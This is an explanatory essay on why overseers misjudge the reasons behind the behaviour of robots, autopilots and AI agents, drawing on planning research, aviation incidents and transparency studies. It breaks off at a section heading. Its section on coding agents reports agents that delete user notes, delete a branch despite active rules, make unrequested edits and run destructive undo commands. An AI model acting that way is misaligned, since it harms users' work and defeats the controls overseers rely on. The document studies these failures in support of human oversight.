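# Correcting an overseer's false beliefs about why an agent behaves as it does

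## How an overseer comes to believe something false about an agent

People who supervise automated machines have to step in when something goes wrong, and to do that well they need to know why the machine is behaving as it is. This applies to a driver watching a car that steers itself, a pilot watching an autopilot, a rescue commander watching a robot search a damaged building, and a programmer watching an AI system edit code. Supervisors mostly infer the reason from the machine's behaviour, and they often infer it wrongly. Research on these mistakes and how to correct them comes from fields that developed separately: the study of pilots and drivers, robotics, automated planning, the psychology of how people understand one another, and more recent work on explaining and testing AI systems.

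The *overseer*, or operator, is the person responsible for watching an agent and stepping in when needed. An *agent* is a robot, automated vehicle or AI system that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. The overseer's *mental model* is a working picture of the agent's goal, what it takes to be true, what it can do and which rules bind it. Psychologists use the term more widely, for the "internal representations that people build based on their experiences in the real world". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) borrows that definition to study how people understand a game-playing program. A *false belief about an agent* is a part of the mental model that is wrong about why the agent acts as it does.

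*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how researchers in automated planning represent what an agent acts on. They list five items: the facts that can be true or false in the agent's world, the actions it can take (each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes), the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A planning program can use this list to look for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. The agent works from one list, and the person watching has another, which is that person's model of the agent. The two lists can differ at any item, and where they do, the agent may not behave as the person expects.

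### A search robot takes the long way round

Suppose a commander sends a search robot to room A of a damaged building. The commander's map shows a short corridor to the room, a route that would use 5 units of time and battery. But rubble blocks the corridor. The robot's sensors have detected it, so the robot sets off on a longer route that uses 9 units. The commander doesn't know about the rubble and sees only that the robot has passed the obvious turning.

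Three explanations come readily to mind, and each calls for a different response. If the corridor is blocked, the commander should leave the robot alone, correct the map and keep human crews from going that way. If the robot has planned badly, the commander should take manual control and drive it back to the corridor. If it is heading for room B, which lies off the same longer route, the commander should stop it and give the order again.

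A commander who wrongly concludes that the robot planned badly will take the controls and drive a working robot up to a heap of rubble, delaying the start of the search of room A. Wrongly concluding that the robot is heading for room B does less harm at first. But if the commander repeats the order, the robot will set off the same way again, and the commander may well decide that it is broken.

An overseer can come to believe something false about an agent without anyone having made a mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues' book gives the example of urban search and rescue, where the human and the robot may start with the same model and then end up with different ones, because the robot has better sensors and keeps acquiring information. The robot's behaviour then becomes puzzling to the human.

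Missing information is only one of the things an overseer can be wrong about. The same detour could have come from any of these:

- **The goal.** A colleague has added a stop at room B, and the commander does not know.
- **The agent's information.** The robot has detected rubble that is missing from the commander's map. This is what has actually happened.
- **Its abilities.** The corridor has a step that the robot cannot climb, though the commander thinks it can.
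- **Its mode.** A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. In a battery-saving mode the robot might avoid a steep ramp that it would take in its normal mode.
- **The rules that bind it.** A standing instruction keeps the robot out from under damaged ceilings.

The goal, starting state and actions in the planner's list of five items cover the first three cases directly. Modes and rules have no entry of their own and appear as changes in which actions the robot may take or in what those actions cost. That may be one reason overseers lose track of them, since a mode can change without anything in the building changing. All five cases look the same to a commander watching from outside.

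### False reasons, wrong predictions and misplaced trust

A false belief about an agent's reasons is different from a wrong prediction, although the two often occur together. Suppose the commander attributes the detour to the rule about ceilings, when the robot is actually avoiding rubble. The commander will correctly predict that the robot will avoid the corridor again tomorrow. Such predictions will keep succeeding until somebody clears the rubble, then fail without warning. Conversely, a commander who understands that the robot is avoiding rubble may still predict the wrong route because they don't know about a second blockage further on.

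Anderson and colleagues showed 124 people with no training in AI a program that played a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the participants predicted which target the program would attack, and at the end they described in their own words how it made its decisions. The researchers scored the predictions and the descriptions separately.

A flaw in the program shows why this was wise. The program appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other choice, so anyone who predicted that it would spare them would have been right. But it wrongly expected heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it was considering an attack on an enemy. This mistake was hard to detect from behaviour alone. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed it, and all eight had seen a display of the program's internal estimates. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation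 in Human-AI Systems*, a review of research on explanation, recommend a similar combination for studying mental models: asking people to predict what the system will do, then interviewing them.

Trust, meaning how far the overseer relies on the agent, is also separate from understanding. A person can rely on an agent to about the right degree while misunderstanding it. A commander might know from long experience that the robot reaches the right room nine times in ten, and check it about as often as it deserves, but still not know whether today's detour is one of the failures. A commander who understands the detour correctly may also come to trust the robot too much, by concluding that it always has a good reason and no longer checking. Trust and understanding do affect each other. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that, in human relationships, people ask for fewer explanations from those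 they trust, so a trusting overseer may hold a false belief for a long time without any occasion to test it.

### Working back from behaviour to reasons

An agent that plans starts from a goal and beliefs about the world and works out what to do. An observer has to work backwards from what the agent did to the goal and beliefs that would have led to it. Researchers call this *inverse planning*. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave the idea a mathematical form and compared it with human judgment.

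The starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The probability of a goal, given the observed actions, is proportional to the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal, multiplied by the probability of the goal before the actions were observed. To estimate the first of these two factors, the observer assumes that agents tend to take the most efficient way to their goals, with some allowance for error.

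In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a solid wall across the middle, and others had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, participants rated B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. They did not do this when the dot made the same movement round a solid wall. If the dot then turned towards B, they immediately came to favour B.

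The best mathematical model, in which the agent could change its goal along the way, correlated 0.97 with the average ratings. A much cruder rule (the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards) reached 0.96, so the high correlation is weak evidence for inverse planning over that rule. Better evidence comes from the trials in which the last move was ambiguous but the whole path was not. In those trials, the participants used the whole path, and the crude rule failed to predict their ratings.

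The participants in this experiment had a great advantage over the commander because they saw the same maze as the dot. The models Baker and colleagues tested also assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. If somebody had filled in the gap but the participants' picture still showed it open, the participants would have reasoned exactly as before and ruled out destination B for no good reason. The commander is in that position, with a map that shows an open corridor.

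### The commander's calculation

It is possible to put numbers on the commander's reasoning. Each hypothesis gets a weight:

weight = prior × exp(−excess cost / λ)

The prior is how probable the commander thought the hypothesis was before the robot moved. The excess cost is how much more the observed route costs than the best route would have cost if the hypothesis were true. The parameter λ (lambda) is how much waste the commander expects from the robot, so the smaller λ is, the more heavily excess cost counts against a hypothesis. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the posterior, which is the hypothesis's probability after the commander has seen the route.

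Let λ be 2. Before the robot sets off, the commander assigns probability 0.90 to the robot heading for room A with the corridor open, 0.03 to room A with the corridor blocked, and 0.07 to room B. If the corridor is open, the route wastes 9 − 5 = 4. If the corridor is blocked, the long route is the best available and wastes nothing. The part of the route seen so far is also the best way to room B, so it wastes nothing under that hypothesis either.

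| Hypothesis | Prior | Excess cost | Weight | Posterior | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, corridor open (bad planning) | 0.90 | 4 | 0.122 | 0.55 | Take manual control |
| Room A, corridor blocked (the truth) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.14 | Leave the robot alone, correct the map |
| Room B | 0.07 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.32 | Stop the robot, repeat the order |

(The posteriors add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The commander now considers the true explanation, a blocked corridor, the least likely of the three. Seeing the detour raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.14, but the commander still considers bad planning by far the most likely. Every step of the inference is sound, and the error came from the map, which made a blocked corridor seem so improbable at the outset.

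The commander's view of the robot's competence determines which of the two false explanations is most probable, but the true one, the blocked corridor, never is. With λ at 1, meaning the commander expects a more efficient robot, the posteriors are about 0.14 for bad planning, 0.26 for the blocked corridor and 0.60 for room B. With λ at 4, they are about 0.77, 0.07 and 0.16. The blocked corridor stays less probable than room B because both explain the route perfectly, so seeing the route leaves their odds at the initial 3 to 7.

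Further observation can strengthen the commander's false belief. If the robot continues past room B to room A, the commander can rule out the room B hypothesis. With λ at 2, the probability of bad planning is then 0.80 and that of a blocked corridor is 0.20. The commander is now more confident that the robot cannot plan, even though it reached the right room by the best available route.

The formula is a simplification. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account, in which the observer holds a range of possible models of the agent and considers how probable the observed path is under each. (The paper's β corresponds to 1/λ in the formula above.) That probability depends on all the other paths the agent might have chosen. Two hypotheses can therefore give a path the same excess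 cost but differ in how well they explain it, if one leaves the agent many good alternatives and the other few.

If room B in the search example had two equally good routes, and each of the other hypotheses allowed only the routes already described, the chance of seeing this particular route given room B would fall to one half. The posteriors would then be about 0.62 for bad planning, 0.17 for the blocked corridor and 0.20 for room B. Room B would be only slightly more probable than the blocked corridor, but the commander would still take control of the robot.

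The fuller account also includes a hypothesis that the table leaves out, that none of the observer's explanations is right. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this in their 2021 paper as an "unknown model" under which any behaviour is equally likely, roughly as if the agent acted at random. It starts with a low prior and becomes more probable when the agent does something that fits none of the explicit hypotheses. A commander who reaches that point at least knows that their explanations are missing something. The commander in the table never gets there, because bad planning and room B fit the behaviour tolerably well, and a false explanation that fits is harder to correct than the lack of one.

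### Why behaviour leaves the reason open

The difficulty in the search example is general. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem "ill-posed", meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. An agent's goals, beliefs, abilities and costs together produce its action, and an observer can usually explain the same action by substituting one of these for another. A robot that avoids a corridor may want to be elsewhere, may have information about the corridor, or may be unable to use it. Each additional thing the observer does not know about the agent adds to the combinations that would have produced the same route.

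In daily life, people can work out why others act as they do because they know roughly what others want, what they can see from where they are standing and what they find tiring. With a robot, much of this knowledge is missing or wrong. Its sensors may detect things that no person in its place would notice, and miss things that any person would. Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term "perceptual belief problem" for this mismatch between what a robot can perceive and process and what people suppose it can. The commander may never have considered that the robot could detect rubble round a corner. The true explanation for its detour would then have had a prior close to zero, and seeing the detour would have done little to raise it.

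If the commander could see what the robot does when the corridor is clear, they could tell whether bad planning or the blocked corridor explains its behavior. A bad planner would presumably still waste effort, while this robot would go straight through. Watching a single run does not provide that comparison.

### How people explain what robots do

Inverse planning describes how an observer weighs explanations against each other, but not which explanations come to mind in the first place. People watching robots seem to draw largely on the explanations they use for other people. In an experiment by de Graaf and Malle, summarised in *Too good to be true* (2024), participants read descriptions of what a robot had done and explained in their own words why it had done it. They attributed intentions to the robot, as they did to humans. The main finding of *Too good to be true* is that people turn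 down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. The observer infers a hidden purpose behind an offer with no visible motive, somewhat as they would for a detour with no visible cause.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested whether a robot's appearance affects the explanations people expect from it. They showed each of 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three household robots: a machine with a single arm and a gripper, a small humanoid, or a robot built to look like a woman. Each participant then wrote the explanations they would expect that robot to give for ten household actions. The researchers classed an explanation as human-like if it referred to a mental capacity such as perceiving, wanting or thinking. The share of human-like explanations was 64% for the one-armed machine, 72% for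 the small humanoid and 74% for the robot that looked like a woman. Only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a feeling, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

So appearance matters somewhat, but the rate of human-like explanations is high whatever the robot looks like. The classification was generous, however. "The fridge was empty" counted as human-like because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implies a desire. A planning robot does have a goal and does respond to its surroundings, so it isn't a mistake to explain its behavior in these terms. The commander who believes that the robot wants to reach room B is right that it has a goal but wrong about what the goal is. The participants were also describing the explanations they expected a robot to give, which may differ from what they would have believed.

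Kopecka and Such discuss an earlier study that asked people directly whether a robot has a mind, and found that they attributed one to it only once it looked sufficiently human. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may attribute mental capacities to robots automatically and then deny them on reflection. If this is right, an overseer can sincerely say that a robot is only a machine and still interpret its movements as if it were a person.

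Overseers also bring expectations from other machines. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this in people who played the strategy game *StarCraft II* alongside an AI helper. The players had spent many hours with commercial games, whose designers make sure that computer-controlled characters nearly always perform as expected, and some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures. Others attributed motives to it, such as "It is scared of the big enemies." Players explained even very simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy, in terms of goals and tactics. They formed these impressions quickly, and many of the impressions lasted. The paper reports these findings as themes without counting how many players showed each, so it is evidence that such beliefs arise and persist, but not of how common they are.

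### A dodge that was not a dodge

In the cases so far, the agent had a reason for its behavior and the observer picked the wrong one. An agent may also have no reason of the kind the observer has in mind. The clearest case comes from *Amidar*, an Atari game that resembles *Pac-Man*. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores points the first time they cover each line segment, while five enemies patrol the grid. Touching an enemy ends the game.

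Druce and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game by trial and error, as part of an American defence research programme on explaining AI. The agent learned to finish all or most of the first level consistently, and it seemed to play with some cunning. It would move towards an enemy, then turn down a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted to build a system to explain such moves. A typical explanation would have been that the agent went west to avoid the enemy, and that it would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

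The researchers could not get sensible explanations out of the explaining system. When they posed alternative situations, the agent did not react consistently. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the fault lay in the agent and not in the explaining system, so they tested the agent by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already covered, and moving the player to other positions. The score plummeted in every case. If the agent had been dodging enemies, the game should have been easier without them.

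They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for choosing between moves. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script requires it. The actor cannot say what the character would have done in other circumstances, because the script does not cover them.

For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built a copy of *Amidar* in which they could change one feature of the game and hold everything else constant. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before play began, which put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by roughly 90%. When they filled in a few segments or started the player from a random position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without covering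 a single segment.

To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained other agents on them from the beginning. Those agents earned 77% of the normal reward on boards with segments filled in and 90% with random starting positions, so difficulty explains little of the collapse in these two conditions. A low score is hard to interpret in the most intuitive test, the removal of enemies, because an agent trained specially for that condition earned only 14% of the normal reward. The filled segments and changed starting positions are therefore better evidence of memorised moves.

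The illusion arose because the enemies in the game follow a fixed timetable and the player always begins in the same place. A memorised series of moves that once slipped between the enemies will therefore work every time, and each time it will look like a narrow escape. An observer who reasons backwards from a move to the plan behind it finds a goal (stay alive) and a belief (an enemy is coming) that would explain the move very well. The observer's mistake is to assume that the move came from a goal and a belief at all.

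Not every game-playing agent is like this. In the experiments by Witty and colleagues, an agent that began each training game with 50 random moves, and so met a wider range of situations, earned almost twice the reward of the standard agent on the altered boards. Druce and colleagues found that an agent trained on 10,000 variants of another game could handle about 90% of variants it had never seen. Two agents can thus make the same last-moment turn, one because of the enemy and the other because of its place in a memorised sequence, and the person watching cannot tell which is which until somebody changes the situation.

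The two kinds of error need different corrections. The commander with the search robot lacks a fact, and learning about the rubble would correct the commander's mental model. The person watching the *Amidar* agent needs to stop explaining its behavior by what it "was trying to do", because another explanation of that kind would only make the false belief more detailed.

There are four main views on how to correct such beliefs. The first is that the operator's displays and training should enable the commander to see which mode the robot is in and what its sensors have found. The second is that the agent should explain itself by reporting the fact the commander is wrong about, in this case the rubble. The third is that the agent should act in a way that makes its purpose easy to read, for instance by choosing a path that nobody could mistake for the way to room B. The fourth is that the agent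 should be tested independently, by changing its situation and recording what it does, because its own account of its reasons may be as misleading as its behaviour.

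## First view: show the operator what the machine is doing

The oldest of the four views comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it grew out of research on airline cockpits. Its proponents argue that operators go wrong because machines don't show what they are doing. A commander who could see that the search robot had entered battery-saving mode would not have to guess why it avoided a ramp. Proponents think the people who design the machine and train its operators should fix this with better displays, fewer modes and more practice with unusual situations.

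In the 1980s Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, collected the questions that pilots asked about their automated cockpits. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended his list, which includes "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They say such questions arise from *automation surprises*, in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Drawing on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots, they concluded that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model has a gap, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

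Crews generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then they might have little time to recover. Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness* helps to explain how a display can fail even when someone reads it. It distinguishes between seeing the state of a system, understanding what that state means, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot can read a mode label correctly and still not know what the aircraft will do in that mode.

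Training could fill some of these gaps, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that new cockpits took more time to teach than airlines had. Some airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When something went wrong, designers tended to reply that the system had performed as designed. Woods and Sarter consider that reply irrelevant because they see these events as failures of coordination between people and machines, not of either alone.

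### How a mode error unfolds

A *mode error* is an action that would be right if the machine were in one mode, when it is actually in another. Suppose the search robot enters battery-saving mode by itself whenever its charge falls below 40%. The error then develops in four steps:

1. **The mode changes.** The charge drops to 39% and the robot begins avoiding steep ramps. Nobody has given an order.
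2. **The cue is weak.** A small battery symbol on the commander's screen turns yellow while the commander is reading a message from another crew.
3. **The operator acts on the old mode.** The commander sends the robot to the next floor, expecting it to use the ramp in front of it.
4. **The response looks like a fault.** The robot turns away from the ramp. The commander decides that its motors are failing and takes manual control.

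*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore prevent the error without changing the user, by removing the battery-saving mode or having the robot ask before entering it. A more prominent signal would give the commander better evidence, while training would make a mode change one of the first explanations to come to mind. In the earlier calculation, training would raise the commander's prior for the true explanation.

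### The Interflug incident over Moscow

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 belonging to the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board. At 1,550 feet, controllers told the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* (2012). The autopilot was on, and the crew put it into go-around mode.

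What happened next depended on two moving surfaces on the aircraft's tail. The elevator is a hinged flap that the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. The stabiliser is the larger surface that the elevator is attached to. The pilot or autopilot adjusts its angle, which is called trimming, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. In go-around mode on this aircraft, the pilot could move the elevator with the column while the autopilot continued to control the stabiliser.

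According to a later summary by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the pilot thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the column forward, which moved the elevator about 14° nose-down. The autopilot was still set to fly the climb, so it countered the pilot's input by moving the stabiliser to 12° nose-up.

At the selected safety altitude, the autopilot changed mode again and switched off because of the force on the column, which its design had prevented at lower altitudes. The pilot was now flying by hand, and the stabiliser setting and go-around power were both pushing the nose up. Even pushing the column fully forward could not overcome their combined effect. The aircraft pitched up, lost speed and stalled, then dropped its nose and recovered with a force of 2.5 times normal gravity. This happened three times according to the BEA and four according to a user-submitted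 account on the Aviation Safety Network. The pilot regained control by reducing engine power and corrected the stabiliser setting only afterwards. The aircraft landed safely.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) wrote that the crew apparently did not realise they were resisting the autopilot. Pushing the control column made sense if it would override the autopilot or turn it off. According to the pilots' manual for the closely related A300, a push of about 33 pounds (15 kilograms) would disconnect the autopilot above 1,500 feet. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, the same push left the autopilot on and caused it to trim the aircraft in the opposite direction.

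The aircraft gave the crew little help in finding this out. The A300's cockpit made a distinctive sound when pilots adjusted the trim with their own switches, but not when the autopilot did. The trim wheel turned almost silently, and no light warned that the aircraft was out of trim. When the autopilot disconnected in the Moscow incident, the crew still did not know the stabiliser's position, and the NTSB attributed the later pitch-ups to this.

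### The same conflict at Nagoya

Three years later, on 26 April 1994, the same kind of conflict killed 264 of the 271 people on a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying the approach by hand and accidentally triggered the go-around lever. The captain noticed immediately and told him to reduce power and disengage. The first officer probably switched off the automatic engine control, but that did not cancel go-around mode. When the crew then turned on the autopilot, probably hoping it would help them return to the approach path, it started in go-around mode.

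The first officer pushed the column forward to descend. Over 18 seconds, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. For a time the elevator and stabiliser roughly balanced each other and the aircraft continued to descend, so its path didn't show how far out of trim it was. Then the engines went to high power as the crew abandoned the landing, which upset the balance. The nose rose to 52°, the speed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover.

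The captain had seen the original change and said so aloud, so a clearer mode label might not have been enough. The crew seem to have believed they had dealt with the go-around command. According to Japan's official *Nagoya Accident Report*, the operating manual also included a caution that the autopilot would keep trimming against a pilot who overrode it. Information about the mode and written instruction, both of which this view recommends, were therefore already present in some form.

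The NTSB proposed stronger versions of both: recurrent training and an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. It also asked for an autopilot that would disconnect when a pilot opposed it, at any height and in any mode. It judged that either the alert or the disconnection would probably have prevented the Nagoya crash. In June 1993, Airbus had offered a partial version of the disconnection that worked above 400 feet. The French aviation authority made modification compulsory in August 1994, after the accident. The FAA (1995), the American aviation regulator, issued a bulletin on training crews not to oppose the autopilot.

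An alert or a training course corrects the pilot's belief that a hard push takes control away from the autopilot. Automatic disconnection instead changes the machine so that the belief becomes true.

The BEA reviewed seven incidents and accidents from 1989 to 1994 and found that the pilot not flying, even when that pilot was an instructor, often missed the conflict too. A second observer with the same displays and training can easily share the first one's false belief. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) concluded that the problem extended beyond any one aircraft type, manufacturer or airline.

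### A ship 17 miles from where its officers thought it was

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed the autopilot was following the planned route using satellite positions. But about 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the satellite antenna had separated, and the receiver had switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from speed and compass heading (NTSB, 1997). Dead reckoning cannot detect a sideways push from wind or current, and the autopilot's software did not check whether the receiver's data were still valid. The ship drifted for more than 30 hours and ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

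The receiver did signal the change. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it chirped for a total of one second, then displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant, but each testified that he had not seen them during his watch. The receiver could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. A second, independent navigation receiver on the bridge gave the ship's true position, and regularly comparing the two positions would have exposed the error.

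The officers interpreted what they saw based on where they already believed the ship was. The chief officer saw an object on radar about when and where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer took no action. He also told the captain that he had seen the second buoy when he had not, because the satellite receiver showed the ship on course. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to respond to these cues.

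### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using was badly miscalibrated, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

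The crew saw contradictory airspeed and altitude readings and treated the problem as one of unreliable instruments. They could hardly have suspected MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed this omission among the contributing factors. It also found that a warning that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, which might have helped, did not work on this aircraft. Even a working warning would have shown only that a sensor was faulty. To connect that fault to the stabiliser's movement, the pilots would have had to know that MCAS existed.

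A different crew had flown the same aircraft the previous evening and encountered the same problem. They did not know about MCAS either, but they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and completed the flight. An operator can therefore find the right intervention while being wrong about the cause or not knowing it.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. This better information led the crew to the right switch, and they cut the power to the motor, but they still did not have enough control to recover. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

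### Showing what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The cockpit cases concern machines whose engineers wrote down every mode. Robots that plan their own actions need to show more. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, use David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that do not let people see what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned a similar complaint into a design scheme in 2014, the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model*. It follows Endsley's three levels of awareness:

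| Level | What the agent shows | On the search robot's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current goal, state and plan | Going to room A by the long route |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan | The sensors have detected rubble in the short corridor |
| 3 | What it expects next, and how sure it is | Arrival in nine minutes, with some risk of another blockage |

In 2016, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the scheme on 30 people who acted as operators directing several uncrewed vehicles, including drones. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each person completed three blocks of eight missions: one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent lacked information that the operator had, such as the commander's intent. The operator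 therefore had to know when to overrule the agent.

As the display showed more information, operators made better choices and trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. But the researchers scored the operators' decisions, not their beliefs. An operator could reject a bad plan by comparing it with the commander's instructions, without correctly understanding why the agent had proposed it. So the experiment supports the transparency model as an aid to decisions, and only indirectly as a way to correct false beliefs.

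In a 2024 review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found signs that transparency improves situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. But more information is not always better. In a 2016 study by Wright, Chen and colleagues, people guided a convoy with help from a route planner that was right about two times in three. People who saw the planner's reasoning were better at rejecting its bad suggestions than people who saw none. A third group, which saw even more information about the reasoning, did worse and accepted more bad suggestions.

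### Thirty incidents with coding agents

The same difficulties have appeared with AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports by users of Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. For each, Yan compared the limit the user was relying on with what the software enforced.

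| What separated the user's belief from the facts | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. It edited files by another route and corrupted one, and the damage reached the backups. |
| The user took a written instruction for an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked to see a list before the agent deleted old notes. The agent deleted thousands of current ones. |
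| The user did not know about a capability | 5 | The user's sign-in email address was available to the model and ended up in ten saved code changes. |
| The user understood the control correctly, and it failed | 3 | The tool listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands. The agent still deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code, twice. |

Several of the 17 closely resemble mode errors. In one, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing silently switched off the user's checks and permissions for three days, while the product's diagnostic tool reported no problem. Conversely, Codex users who had chosen full access, with no requests for approval, found that the agent could not make deletions they had expressly authorised. A hidden policy for each task overrode the setting on the screen, and the only explanation users got was "blocked by policy".

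Yan concludes, as holders of the first view would expect, that making existing controls more reliable would have addressed only the three failures in the last row, and that addressing most of the others required showing users what each control covered. The line between the categories is debatable, however. Yan classes the safety rules that failed to load as a control that worked as built, but a user who had followed the documentation might reasonably call that a defect.

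None of the 30 reports described a user noticing a problem before the agent's action began. Users noticed during the action in nine incidents, after it but before any further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. Intervening fully contained the problem in six incidents, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, the user did not try or the report left the outcome unclear. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the command would also destroy unsaved work.

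These figures describe the chosen incidents and don't measure how often such incidents happen. Yan deliberately selected well-documented cases, some of which shared the same underlying defect, and coded them all alone, without the planned consistency check. The timing figures need particular care because a report generally had to describe an action with real consequences to be included. A user who spotted trouble early and prevented it would probably have had nothing to report, so the absence of early detection is partly a result of how Yan built the sample.

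### When the display is right and the belief is still wrong

An accurate display can still leave an overseer with a false belief about why an agent behaves as it does. Suppose the search robot's screen shows that its mode is normal and its destination is room A. The commander can now rule out that it is heading for room B. But the commander still does not know about the rubble and so, as in the earlier calculation, becomes more confident that the robot has planned badly.

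Holders of the first view can reply that such a display shows too little. In a machine with engineered modes, the state and the rules together are often the whole reason for what it does. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is in go-around mode, and that this mode trims against the column, knows why the stabiliser is moving. For an agent that plans, level 2 of the transparency model also includes the agent's reasoning, so the search robot's display would mark the rubble on the map.

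This reply works well when engineers know the agent's reasons. It helps less with an agent like the *Amidar* one, which had memorised its moves and had no written rules for a display to show. Even a robot that plans from an explicit list of facts may have thousands of them, and a screen that showed them all would make the rubble as easy to miss as the letters "DR" were on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge. Designers therefore have to choose what to show before they know what the operator will get wrong.

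## Second view: let the agent explain where the operator's picture is wrong

On the second view, the agent should work out which of the overseer's beliefs makes its behaviour puzzling and then correct that belief. A display shows every operator the same things, but an explanation can address what a particular operator believes at that moment. The most developed version of this view comes from automated planning, where a group at Arizona State University published its first paper on the idea in 2017.

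Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) complained in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that earlier planning programs explained their plans entirely in terms of their own model, a practice the researchers called a "soliloquy". An engineer who knows the model well can use such an explanation to find a bug, but it doesn't help somebody who has a different model in mind. Suppose the search robot reported that the long route was the lowest-cost way to room A. That would be true, but a commander whose map shows an open corridor would take it as further evidence that the robot plans badly.

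A proposal called *model reconciliation* starts from the disagreement between the robot's model and the person's model of the robot. A plan puzzles the person when it is the best plan in the first model but not in the second, so the robot should tell the person the facts that make the difference.

One fact from the agent can correct an overseer's beliefs more than any amount of watching. In the earlier calculation, the commander saw the detour and still gave only a 0.14 probability that the corridor was blocked. Suppose the robot reports the rubble and the commander believes it. The commander can then rule out bad planning, which assumed an open corridor, and the only alternative left is that the robot is heading for room B. If rubble was equally likely whichever room the robot was heading for, the probability that it is taking the best route to room A rises to 0.93.

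### The formal problem

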